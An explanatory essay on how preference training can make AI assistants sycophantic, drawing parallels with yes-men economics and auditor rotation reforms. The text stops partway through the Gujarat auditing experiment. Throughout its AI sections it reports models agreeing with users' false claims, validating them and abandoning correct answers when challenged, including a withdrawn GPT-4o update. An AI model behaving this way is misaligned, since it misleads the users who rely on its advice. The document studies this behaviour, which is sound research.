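# Separating the source of reward from the person being advised in AI training

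## Who rewards an adviser, and why does it matter if it is the person advised?

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with, validate or praise its user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Companies train these models partly by having people mark the responses they like, then making similar responses more likely. When the people who mark the responses are also the people asking for advice, the assistant is in roughly the position of a financial adviser whose clients set his salary after each meeting.

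The problem is much older than AI. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, and bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Regulators and courts have tried to make advisers' rewards depend less on parties with an interest in the answer, with mixed results. AI developers now face similar choices.

### What counts as sycophancy

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, trace the word "sycophant" to ancient Athens and its rules on the export of figs. There it meant someone who used false accusations for personal advantage. The modern sense of sycophancy, servile flattery to gain favour, still implies a motive. A language model can flatter without a motive if flattering responses scored well during training.

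Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measure how often a model endorses a false belief that the user states or implies through the framing of a question ("why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?"). *Pander Score* (2026) covers only factual claims, not praise or emotional validation, and counts a model as pandering when its support for a claim follows the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence from the user justifies. Suppose a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the assistant agrees, but would have agreed just as readily if the user had said Sydney. Shapira and colleagues' measure would count only the agreement about Sydney, while *Pander Score* would count both answers as pandering.

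The broad definition at the top includes praise and validation but excludes agreement with a user who is right. Validating a claim that warrants correction is *inappropriate agreement*. The distinction matters when someone tests a remedy, because a developer could reduce inappropriate agreement by making the assistant contradict everyone.

Batzner and colleagues also complain that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. They suggest "agreeableness bias" as a more honest label for what many tests detect. That seems a fair criticism of the word, but it does less to weaken the practical worry, since an assistant that drops a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" has misinformed the user whether or not anyone felt flattered.

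### Where the signal comes from at each stage of training

Developers train an assistant in stages, and a different party supplies the signal at each.

In *pre-training*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. The training signal comes from the text itself, and there is no user or grader yet. The model can still learn to defer to people, because the collection contains many examples of people deferring to one another.

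In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example responses. The training signal comes from whoever produced the examples: hired writers, the developer's staff, or another language model.

*Preference training* uses judgments about which of several responses is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. In the standard method, as Shapira and colleagues describe it, the developer fits the scores so that the gap between two of them predicts how often people would prefer one response to the other. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. A later method, direct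 preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

Preference training can use many kinds of judge. Users supply end-user feedback when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers. A third-party rater is hired to judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote. In author-coupled labelling, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Some developers use a language model as the judge, usually with written criteria, and call the result AI feedback.

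In reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores the response by comparing it with a known answer, running a test or using a proof checker. People still choose the problems and write the checks, but the user's opinion of the answer doesn't affect the score. If such a reward favoured agreement over correctness, Shapira and colleagues would attribute this to a badly specified check.

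The user can therefore most directly become the source of reward during preference training. Sycophancy often becomes more pronounced after this stage, according to the literature that Shapira and colleagues review. In the most public case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became conspicuously flattering. The company blamed this partly on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback.

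### Who is judged, who pays, who chooses, who relies

Any advice involves four roles: the person whose work, claim or condition is being judged, the person who pays the adviser or otherwise rewards the advice, the person who chooses the adviser, and the person who relies on the advice. One person can hold several of these roles, and the combinations vary a good deal between professions.

| Adviser | Who is judged | Who pays or rewards | Who chooses the adviser | Who relies on the advice |
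|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company auditor | The company's managers, through its accounts | The company | The company's board, often with a shareholder vote | Investors and lenders |
| Bond-rating agency | The seller of the bond | The seller | The seller | Buyers of the bond |
| Court expert hired by one side | That side, through its claim | That side | That side | The judge or jury |
| Doctor paid partly on patient ratings | The patient, through a condition or a request | An employer or insurer, using a formula that includes the patient's rating | The patient, often from a limited list | The patient |
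| Chatbot trained on user clicks | The user, through claims, work and plans | The user, through clicks that the developer turns into a reward | The user, or the user's employer | The user |

In the first three rows, the party that wants a favourable opinion pays for it, and outsiders are harmed if the opinion is wrong. Managers who pressure an auditor often know what the accounts conceal. In the chatbot row, the user who gives the reward is also the person misled. The doctor's position is the closest human parallel, because the patient who gives a poor rating after being refused an antibiotic is the same patient who would have taken it needlessly.

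This could make the chatbot's case easier or harder than the auditor's. A company with bad accounts gains from a clean audit, at least for a while, but a chatbot user with a bad business plan gains nothing from hearing that it is brilliant. The user is better off with the truth, and would presumably give different feedback after discovering that the praise was wrong. But people mostly ask for advice about things they cannot judge for themselves, so many never find out. Chatbot advice also has no equivalent of the defrauded investor, an outsider who can show losses and has a reason to sue or lobby for new rules.

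### Prendergast's yes men

A boss who sincerely wants accurate information can still end up surrounded by people who agree with her, a result usually blamed on vanity. The economist Canice Prendergast (1993) showed this in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. It can happen when a firm has no objective measure of a worker's output and must rely on someone's judgment. The economist Robin Hanson describes the set-up in plain words in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate some number. An employee can study the question, and the harder he works, the more accurate his finding. The boss also has a rough estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can reward good work only by paying according to how close the employee's report comes to her own estimate. The employee then has a reason to find out what she thinks and shade his report toward it.

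In an invented example of this incentive, a manager wants to know how many months a project will take, and her private hunch is 10. She asks an analyst to study it and offers him a bonus of 1,000 dollars, minus 50 dollars times the square of the difference between his report and her hunch. The error variance (the average squared error) is 1 for a careful study, 5 for a careless one, and 3 for her hunch. All the errors are independent, and neither the manager nor the analyst has any other information.

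The scheme works well as long as the analyst has no idea what she thinks. His own finding is then his best guess at her hunch, because both are estimates of the same truth, so he does best by reporting it honestly. He also earns more by being careful. The expected squared gap between his report and her hunch is 1 + 3 = 4 after a careful study and 5 + 3 = 8 after a careless one, so his expected bonus is 800 dollars with care and 600 without it.

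Now suppose that his careful study gives 14 months, and a colleague then tells him the manager is thinking of 10. The rumour is unreliable, with an error variance of 4. His own finding is no better a guide to her hunch, since its error variance of 1 and her hunch's 3 also add up to 4. He therefore gives the two equal weight and guesses that she believes 12. He reports 12, because that brings an expected bonus of 900 dollars, compared with 700 for reporting 14. The manager rightly gives a careful study three times the weight of her hunch. If the rumour is right, she settles on 11.5 months, when she would have settled on 13 had he reported his actual finding. She cannot reliably work out that finding from his report, because he would also have reported 12 if his finding and the rumour had both been 12.

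The analyst also has less reason to work carefully if he hears the rumour before he does the study. Careful work then adds only about 33 dollars to his expected bonus, instead of 200, because he can earn most of the money by relying on the rumour. The more accurately he knows her hunch, the less useful his report is to her, and if he knew it exactly, he would simply repeat it.

A flat wage, the same whatever the analyst reports, removes his reason to shade, so if he finds 14 he can say 14. It also removes his reason to study carefully, and his honest finding now has an error variance of 5. In this example the two effects cancel out. Once the manager has combined the report with her hunch as well as she can, her final estimate has an error variance of about 1.9, whether the report is careful and shaded or careless and honest. A careful, honest report would have brought it down to 0.75, and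 her hunch alone leaves it at 3. If the rumour were more accurate, the flat wage would be the better choice. Prendergast describes this trade-off and concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay in order to keep its workers honest. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to skip preference training and lose whatever it teaches an assistant about being useful.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute how general the result is. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they argue that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker. If they are right, yes men result from crude pay rules rather than from subjective evaluation itself. This is only limited reassurance about AI training, because a thumbs-up button is a very crude way to reward a model.

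Later work suggests that facts alone may not solve the problem. In *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting*, Boot, Milbourn and Thakor (2002) let the firm observe how every accepted project turns out, and analysts in their model still lean toward the boss's view. A vice-president who hears "reject this project" cannot tell whether the project or the analyst is bad, and the more she believed in the project, the more she suspects the analyst. Rejected projects never produce a result that could vindicate him. A flat wage makes the analyst in their model honest, but it tends not to last, because an analyst who turns out to be talented will leave unless the firm pays him more, and the firm will want to dismiss one it is overpaying. Similarly, a user who is confident of something false probably takes a correction as evidence that the assistant is no good.

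On Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that the boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, while real bosses with yes men advertise theirs. He attributes this to office politics, since the boss has her own boss, who will think less of her if her staff disagree with her. Chatbot users also reveal their opinions, but for a different reason. It is hard to ask for advice on a plan without describing it, and the description usually shows what the user hopes to hear.

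There is some evidence that people behave as the theory predicts. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues ran a large randomized field experiment among local civil servants in China and found that they try to influence the particular person who evaluates them. In theory, adding rivals is not a safe remedy. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, model employees who compete for a prize and find that the competition itself can turn them into yes men.

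### The remedy in general form

The obvious response is to base the adviser's reward on a judgment that the person advised does not control. In *Dysmemic Pressure*, McEntire (2025) argues for this in organizations. Distortion grows when whoever uses information also evaluates whoever produces it, so an engineer should report to an independent quality department and not to the manager who writes his performance review. McEntire reaches this conclusion by combining older theories and illustrating them with disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, so the principle is plausible but largely untested.

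How much separation can achieve depends on why judges favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues consider two reasons. The first is that a judge may share the user's mistake and so mark the agreeing answer as correct. Having someone other than the user judge the answers should help with this, and the researchers conjecture, but have not tested, that author-coupled labelling, in which the user is the judge, produces more sycophantic models than independent labelling. The second is that a judge may prefer the response that seems kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief, and an independent judge can do that just as easily.

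AI developers can separate the source of reward from the person being advised in several ways. They can limit how much end-user feedback counts in training, or leave it out. They can use a program to check answers against known solutions and reward the correct ones. They can hire third-party raters or subject experts to judge responses to prompts that other people wrote, or have a language model judge responses against written criteria. They can also train on synthetic examples in which the right response stays the same whatever the user believes.

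## How does training on approval produce agreement, and how much sycophancy does it explain?

Replacing the judge can reduce sycophancy only to the extent that judges' preferences cause it. Two papers from 2026 seem to conflict on how much of it they cause. Shapira and colleagues prove that preference training amplifies agreement with false claims when the reward model favours answers that agree, and they find that public reward models often do. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured several models at each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began.

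### How optimization amplifies agreement

Let *x* be a prompt and *y* a possible answer. Before preference training, the model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y* | *x*), and afterwards with probability π(*y* | *x*). The reward model gives the answer a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). Shapira and colleagues analyse the standard training goal, which is to choose π so as to maximize

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

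The average is over the new model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β is the optimization strength. A small β penalizes any movement heavily, so the model stays close to its earlier behaviour, while a large β lets it move further towards high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

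π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β *r*(*x*, *y*)) / Z

Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by the exp term, a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's score. It then divides by Z, the average weight over the old model's answers, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. With β at 2, if one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4. In this idealized picture, an answer that the old model would never have given keeps a probability of zero, so preference training only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give.

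To track sycophancy, take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let *g*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it does not. The rate of agreement before training is the average of *g* over the old model's answers. The rate after training is the average of *g* × exp(β *r*) over those same answers, divided by Z. Subtracting one from the other gives the paper's central result:

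change in agreement = Cov(*g*, exp(β *r*)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry more weight than the others. Because *g* is always 0 or 1, the result can also take a more useful form:

change in agreement = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / Z

In this version, *p* is the share of the old model's answers that agree with the false claim, *m*₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the average weight of the rest.

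Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with a false claim, that every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correcting answer 0, and that β is 2. The weights are then exp(1), or about 2.72, for agreement and 1 for correction. Z is 1.86, so agreement rises by 0.25 × 1.72 / 1.86, or about 23 percentage points, from 50% to about 73%. If 2% of the answers agreed at the start, the same reward model and β would raise agreement to only about 5%.

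The difference comes from *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.02 in the second. A model that almost always corrects the claim produces very few agreeing answers for training to amplify, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in the truth nearly eliminates the effect. But the model has to remain confident when the user states the false claim. A model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally and still answer Sydney half the time to a user who believes it, and *p* for that user's prompt is then 50%.

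Confidence also protects less when optimization is strong. In both versions of the example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72. With β at 10, it would multiply them by about 148, and the model that initially agreed 2% of the time would end up agreeing about 75% of the time.

### From judges' choices to scores

When β is small, exp(β *r*) is close to 1 + β *r*, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting answers. The change is roughly β × *p* × (1 − *p*) × the gap between the two averages, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap.

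Under strong optimization, average scores can be a misleading guide to whether training will increase agreement, because exponential weights favour extreme scores. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 10%, which flatter unusually well, score 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to make the model more honest. If half the answers agree at the start, a β of 0.5 does lower agreement to about 45%, but a β of 2 raises it to about 85%, nearly all of it from the answers that score 3.

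The gap comes from the judges. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a widely used formula for linking scores to judges' choices, a gap of 0.5 means that judges pick the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. With β at 1, the model in the first example would also agree 62% of the time. With β at 2, it would agree 73% of the time, so training would have amplified the judges' fairly mild preference for agreement.

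Judges may pick agreeing answers over corrections more often than not and still produce a reward model that favours correction, at least on average and under weak optimization. Suppose that judges prefer 90% of the agreeing answers to a correction six times in ten, but the other 10% are so grovelling that judges reject them 99 times in 100. The agreeing answers still win about 54% of all comparisons, yet their average score is slightly below that of the corrections, because a near-unanimous defeat lowers the average far more than a narrow win raises it. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general.

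The formulas assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit it, and training that reaches the optimum. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, so the formulas predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the gap in three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. They added pressure from the user to factual questions, either a wrong guess ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to an answer the model had already given ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and the reward models scored all 128.

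The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" challenge, and it was similar across reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The reward therefore favours agreement with a false belief on a lot of prompts, but correction scored higher on most of them. The figure is also uncertain because the agreeing and correcting answers came from two different sets of instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging tone of the agreeing answers as much as the agreement. Some of the prompts are also odd choices for a test of false beliefs, such as one in which the user asks the assistant for its favourite colour and guesses blue.

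The best-of-N test partly answers the worry about tone. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimization without further training. The researchers divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then generated new answers with a different model that had no instructions to do either. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it had scored higher and fell on the others. Some match was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the gap in scores did carry over from answers written under instructions to agree or correct to answers written without them.

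The paper also compares one 8-billion-parameter model before and after RLHF, and the later version was more sycophantic. This is the paper's only direct test of what preference training did to a finished model, and one pair of checkpoints cannot show what is typical.

### How much is there before preference training

Yang and colleagues made that comparison more widely, using three families of models whose developers publish a copy, or checkpoint, from each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The first checkpoint in each family is the base model, which has been through pre-training but not SFT. The researchers ran three existing tests on the checkpoints.

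SycEval measures whether a model abandons a correct answer when challenged with a wrong one. It uses 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions. The challenge is plain at first, then comes with a claim of expertise, an invented justification and finally an invented citation. In the opinion test by Perez and colleagues, a user gives a short autobiography that includes a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks which side the model takes. A model that sided with users as often as against them would score 50%. ELEPHANT covers personal advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and the community decided that they had. A language model judges whether each response validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should have questioned.

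| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
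| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's score. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. For OLMo 3, a final stage of RLVR raised the opinion score by a further 11.7 points, a larger change than preference training had made.

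The 92% figure slightly overstates the case. It comes from Tülu 3 on the opinion test, where a model that sided with users at random would score 50%. The SFT checkpoint had about 83% of the excess over 50% that the model showed after preference training. The averages also hide larger changes in opposite directions. On the Reddit posts, preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of avoiding direct guidance from 66% to 84% but lowered its rate of accepting the poster's framing from 88% to 71%. The ELEPHANT average in the table includes neither measure. When Yang and colleagues asked for a bare verdict on the same posts, the rate at which SmolLM3 wrongly cleared the poster fell from 82% to 54% after preference training, but the rate rose slightly in the other two model families. Preference training can evidently change a model's sycophancy substantially, but it did not consistently raise or lower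 it.

The base-model scores need more caution because models at that stage often produce rambling or malformed text. The researchers' filter for coherent and relevant replies kept only 15–48% of the base models' ELEPHANT responses, and the table counts only those. Some of the jump at SFT must therefore come from models learning to hold a conversation at all. But holding a conversation doesn't require validating users as often as OLMo 3 did. After SFT, it emotionally validated the user in 84% of its coherent replies to advice questions, compared with 19% for people who answered the same questions.

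Other research suggests that two habits with different origins lie behind these scores. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The habit of dropping an earlier answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. Deference to claims in the prompt could alone explain the high SycEval scores of the base models above, because the pushback in that test always named a particular wrong answer and came before the question half the time.

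Deference of this kind can appear before any judge has approved or rejected a model's answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work on an earlier model, OLMo 2, which became sensitive to suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pre-training.

### What the training data contain

Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training data. For each of 450 questions, they recorded a model's internal activity as it gave an answer that matched the user's opinion and as it gave the opposite answer. They used the average difference between the two as a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the model's activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic in open conversation, but had much less effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each set of training examples activated the direction.

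The SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. The researchers say this suggests that models are most exposed to sycophancy during SFT, but caution that the measure does not establish cause.

The datasets' average scores are weaker evidence than the stage-by-stage scores. The highest-scoring datasets include arithmetic problems about a Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle and another who takes his children swimming, so the direction may be detecting cheerful prose about named people as much as flattery. Average scores also omit the difference between chosen and rejected answers, which is what preference training learns from. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction. Shapira and colleagues describe this kind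 of tilt, although in these models it seldom led to a large rise in measured sycophancy.

### How much a new judge could change

The two sets of results are compatible. Shapira and colleagues show that agreement rises where the reward favours it and falls where the reward favours correction, and they found that the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Small net changes in both directions, like those in the nine comparisons, are roughly what one would expect from such a mixture. The theory explains how preference training changes a habit of agreeing, but it takes the habit's initial strength, *p*, as given. Pre-training and SFT largely determine *p*.

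If a judge is neutral, favouring neither agreement nor correction, the reward gap is zero and preference training leaves the model as sycophantic as SFT made it. In the nine comparisons, the largest increase a neutral judge would have prevented is the 7.2 points that Tülu 3 gained on the opinion test. In the four cases where preference training reduced sycophancy, a neutral judge would have left the model more sycophantic than the existing judge did.

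A judge who actively rewards correction could do more. Suppose that SFT leaves a model agreeing with 85% of its users' false claims, and that β is 2. Under the idealized formula, agreement would fall to about 68% if answers that correct the user scored 0.5 higher than answers that agree. To bring agreement down to 50%, they would have to score about 0.87 higher, and so win roughly 70% of comparisons against agreeing answers. A judge who is independent of the user won't necessarily reward correction this way, since an outsider can also favour the kinder answer. Developers can instead change the score directly, for instance by subtracting a penalty for agreement.

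The study by Yang and colleagues may also understate the role of approval because, as they note, larger commercial models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had been through preference training of their own. If they learned to flatter from their judges, the smaller models could have copied the habit during SFT, and a stage-by-stage comparison would not attribute it to approval. As a preliminary check, the researchers scored human preference data from outside these recipes, and it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did. That check is subject to the same doubts about the direction itself, and it cannot show what the commercial models passed on.

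The models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently. The study did not compare preference training based on users' clicks with preference training based on other judges. The name of one SmolLM3 preference dataset suggests that it paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. If so, answers may have been labelled better because they came from the larger model, not because a person preferred them. A modest average effect under recipes like these is weak evidence that the effect would be modest at a company that puts heavy weight on user feedback, as OpenAI did before it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

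If flattery passes from one model to the next through SFT data, a developer who changes the judge but still trains on answers from older assistants will keep much of what the old judges rewarded. The new judge would have to choose the SFT examples as well as the winning answers in preference training.

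## Did changing who appoints and pays auditors make them more truthful?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a more accommodating one if it expects an unwelcome opinion. Accountants call this opinion shopping. It can affect audits even if it is rare, because an auditor who fears losing a client may soften an opinion before the client starts looking.

Rotation rules make companies change auditors from time to time, but the companies still choose and pay them. South Korea has gone further and lets a regulator choose the auditor for some years. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers ran an experiment in which the industrial plants being audited no longer chose or paid their auditors.

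| Reform | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | How long the auditor can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner rotation (United States) | The company | The company | Five years for the partner, no limit for the firm |
| Firm rotation (European Union) | The company | The company | Usually ten years, longer in some countries |
| Designation (South Korea) | A regulator, after six years of free choice | The company | Three years for a designated auditor |
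| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by random draw | A central pool, at a fixed fee | One year, then a new draw |

### Making companies change auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It bars the partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews the work, from serving the same client for more than five years in a row, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. The Act also moved the hiring of auditors from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditors.

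In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors, asked whether companies should have to change audit firms as well. Companies and audit firms mostly opposed the idea. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid the board from requiring it. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea the next year.

A European Union regulation passed in 2014 and in effect since 2016 requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. South Africa's audit regulator adopted a ten-year limit due to start in April 2023, but the Supreme Court of Appeal struck it down that May. The court held that the regulator had exceeded its legal powers, so the ruling is not evidence about whether rotation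 works.

Rotating firms does more than rotating partners to reduce what an auditor can lose by standing up to a client. Suppose an audit firm earns $200,000 a year in profit from a client and hopes to keep it for ten more years. If the firm refuses to approve misleading accounts and the client leaves, the firm loses $2 million. Partner rotation doesn't change this sum, because the firm keeps the client when the partner moves on. If a rotation rule requires the client to change firms in three years, the loss falls to $600,000, and in the final year the firm has no future fees from that client to protect. But the firm still needs other clients, and they may avoid a firm known for being strict. Each compulsory change also gives the company another chance to look for a more lenient auditor.

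Some of the best evidence on partner rotation comes from China. An auditor who finds an error can require the company to correct its accounts before publishing them. Outsiders normally see only the corrected version, but Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, had data on the corrections themselves. They concluded that compulsory partner rotation improved audits in the years immediately surrounding the change. According to Accounting and Business (2018), a magazine for accountants, auditors changed the accounts in three-quarters of cases just before or just after a rotation. The finding depends on how that rate compares with the rate in other years, when auditors may also correct accounts often.

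The improvement before the change is more surprising than the one after it, because the departing partner still has the same client and is paid by the same people as the year before. But the partner now knows that a colleague will soon review the file. Supporters of rotation call this a peer-review effect. If that explains the improvement, much of the benefit comes from expecting someone else to check the work, and a regulator could get that benefit without requiring rotation. The improvement after the change may have a less flattering explanation, which is that the incoming partner demands a few corrections simply to look thorough.

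The benefit may also depend on local conditions. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) studied 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011 and found that audits improved for three years after a compulsory change of audit partner. The gains were largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms, and the study found no improvement where legal institutions were stronger or a few firms dominated the market. Four firms audit most large companies in the United States and Europe, where auditors also face a serious risk of lawsuits, so the same change may not improve audits there.

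Partners can sometimes undo a rotation by later returning to the client. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* examines Chinese partners who returned to a former client after a compulsory break. They tended to treat these clients more favourably, measured by how often they issued modified opinions, in which an auditor states a reservation about the accounts. CUHK Business School raises a similar doubt about rotation when the outgoing auditor and the successor are closely connected, since a partner has less to fear from a successor who is a friend.

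Opponents of rotation reasonably object that a new auditor knows less about the client. Someone who has audited a manufacturer for eight years may know which subsidiary always overvalues its inventory. A new partner can draw on the firm's files and staff, but a new firm starts with much less, so the results for partner rotation in China are a poor guide to firm rotation.

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that Italian companies reported lower-quality earnings in the first three years under a new firm than in later years. This fits the objection, but it can't show how the audits would have turned out if the old firms had stayed. The effect of the EU rule is harder to isolate because the same regulation also restricted the other services auditors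 could sell to their clients.

### Letting a regulator choose

South Korea's reform followed a large accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding and Marine Engineering. The government already chose auditors for companies with excessive debts or a record of falsified results, which made up 6.9% of listed companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Firms face more auditing scrutiny* (2017). The Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, proposed extending the practice to roughly 40% of listed companies. A company would choose its own auditor for six years, and the authorities would choose for the next three years from a list of three firms proposed by the company.

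The law kept the cycle of six years and three. If a company appoints its own auditor for six consecutive years, the authorities designate one for the next three, according to The Asia Business Daily. In November 2022, the financial supervisor told 1,469 companies who their auditor would be, according to the newspaper's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies*. Companies can ask for a different auditor, but such requests had fallen by 55%.

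During the three designated years, a company can't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. But it still pays the auditor, and at any given time other companies are free to choose their own, so a reputation for leniency continues to help an auditor win clients.

Designation should also affect auditors during the six free years, because they know that a successor they had no part in choosing will eventually look at the same accounts. In January 2020, Park reported in *Financial Authorities to Establish Coordination Body for Auditor 'Opinion Discrepancies'* that the Korean authorities were setting up a body to mediate between old and new auditors, because they expected disputes over correcting past errors to increase significantly. Such disputes would suggest fresh scrutiny, but they wouldn't prove that audits had improved, because a designated auditor can protect itself by blaming its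 predecessor for anything doubtful.

The evidence on quality is thin. The Asia Business Daily reported in June 2023 that the system had a record of improving accounting transparency, but this is a general judgment, not a measured effect. Data from before the reform are of limited help because the companies whose auditors the government chose in those years were already in trouble. Their accounts would probably have looked worse than other companies' even if designation improved them. The six-year cycle allows a fairer comparison because companies come under designation when their years of choosing their own auditors run out, not because someone suspects them of fraud.

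Companies have complained about a large increase in audit hours and costs. Some of the extra hours may be what the reform intended, if auditors had previously been doing too little. The authorities seem to see it that way. *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes a February 2026 plan to look first at companies whose auditors spent less time on the work. But costs can also rise because a company that has to accept a particular auditor has little power to negotiate the price.

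The government has since loosened the system. In May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Auditor Designation Deferral" for Companies with Excellent Accounting and Audit Governance*, it created a legal basis for letting well-governed companies put off designation for three years, so they could choose their own auditors for nine years in a row. This may be sensible if good governance makes opinion shopping less likely, but officials now have to judge governance, which is harder than checking whether a company has chosen its own auditor for six years.

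Korea sorts audit firms into four groups by size and ability to cover damages, and only firms in the top group could be designated to audit large listed companies. The Asia Business Daily reported that draft rules from July 2026 would open this work to mid-sized firms with high audit-quality scores. Firms that can win larger assignments through good scores have a reason to do careful work, which designation alone doesn't provide.

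### Taking away both the choice and the payment

The Gujarat experiment went furthest and is by far the best test of whether separation makes auditors more truthful. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The auditors measured smoke and waste water instead of checking accounts, but they had the same conflict of interest as financial auditors. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the regulator.

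The scheme already had a stricter rotation rule than the EU's, with audit firms limited to three years in a row at the same plant. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

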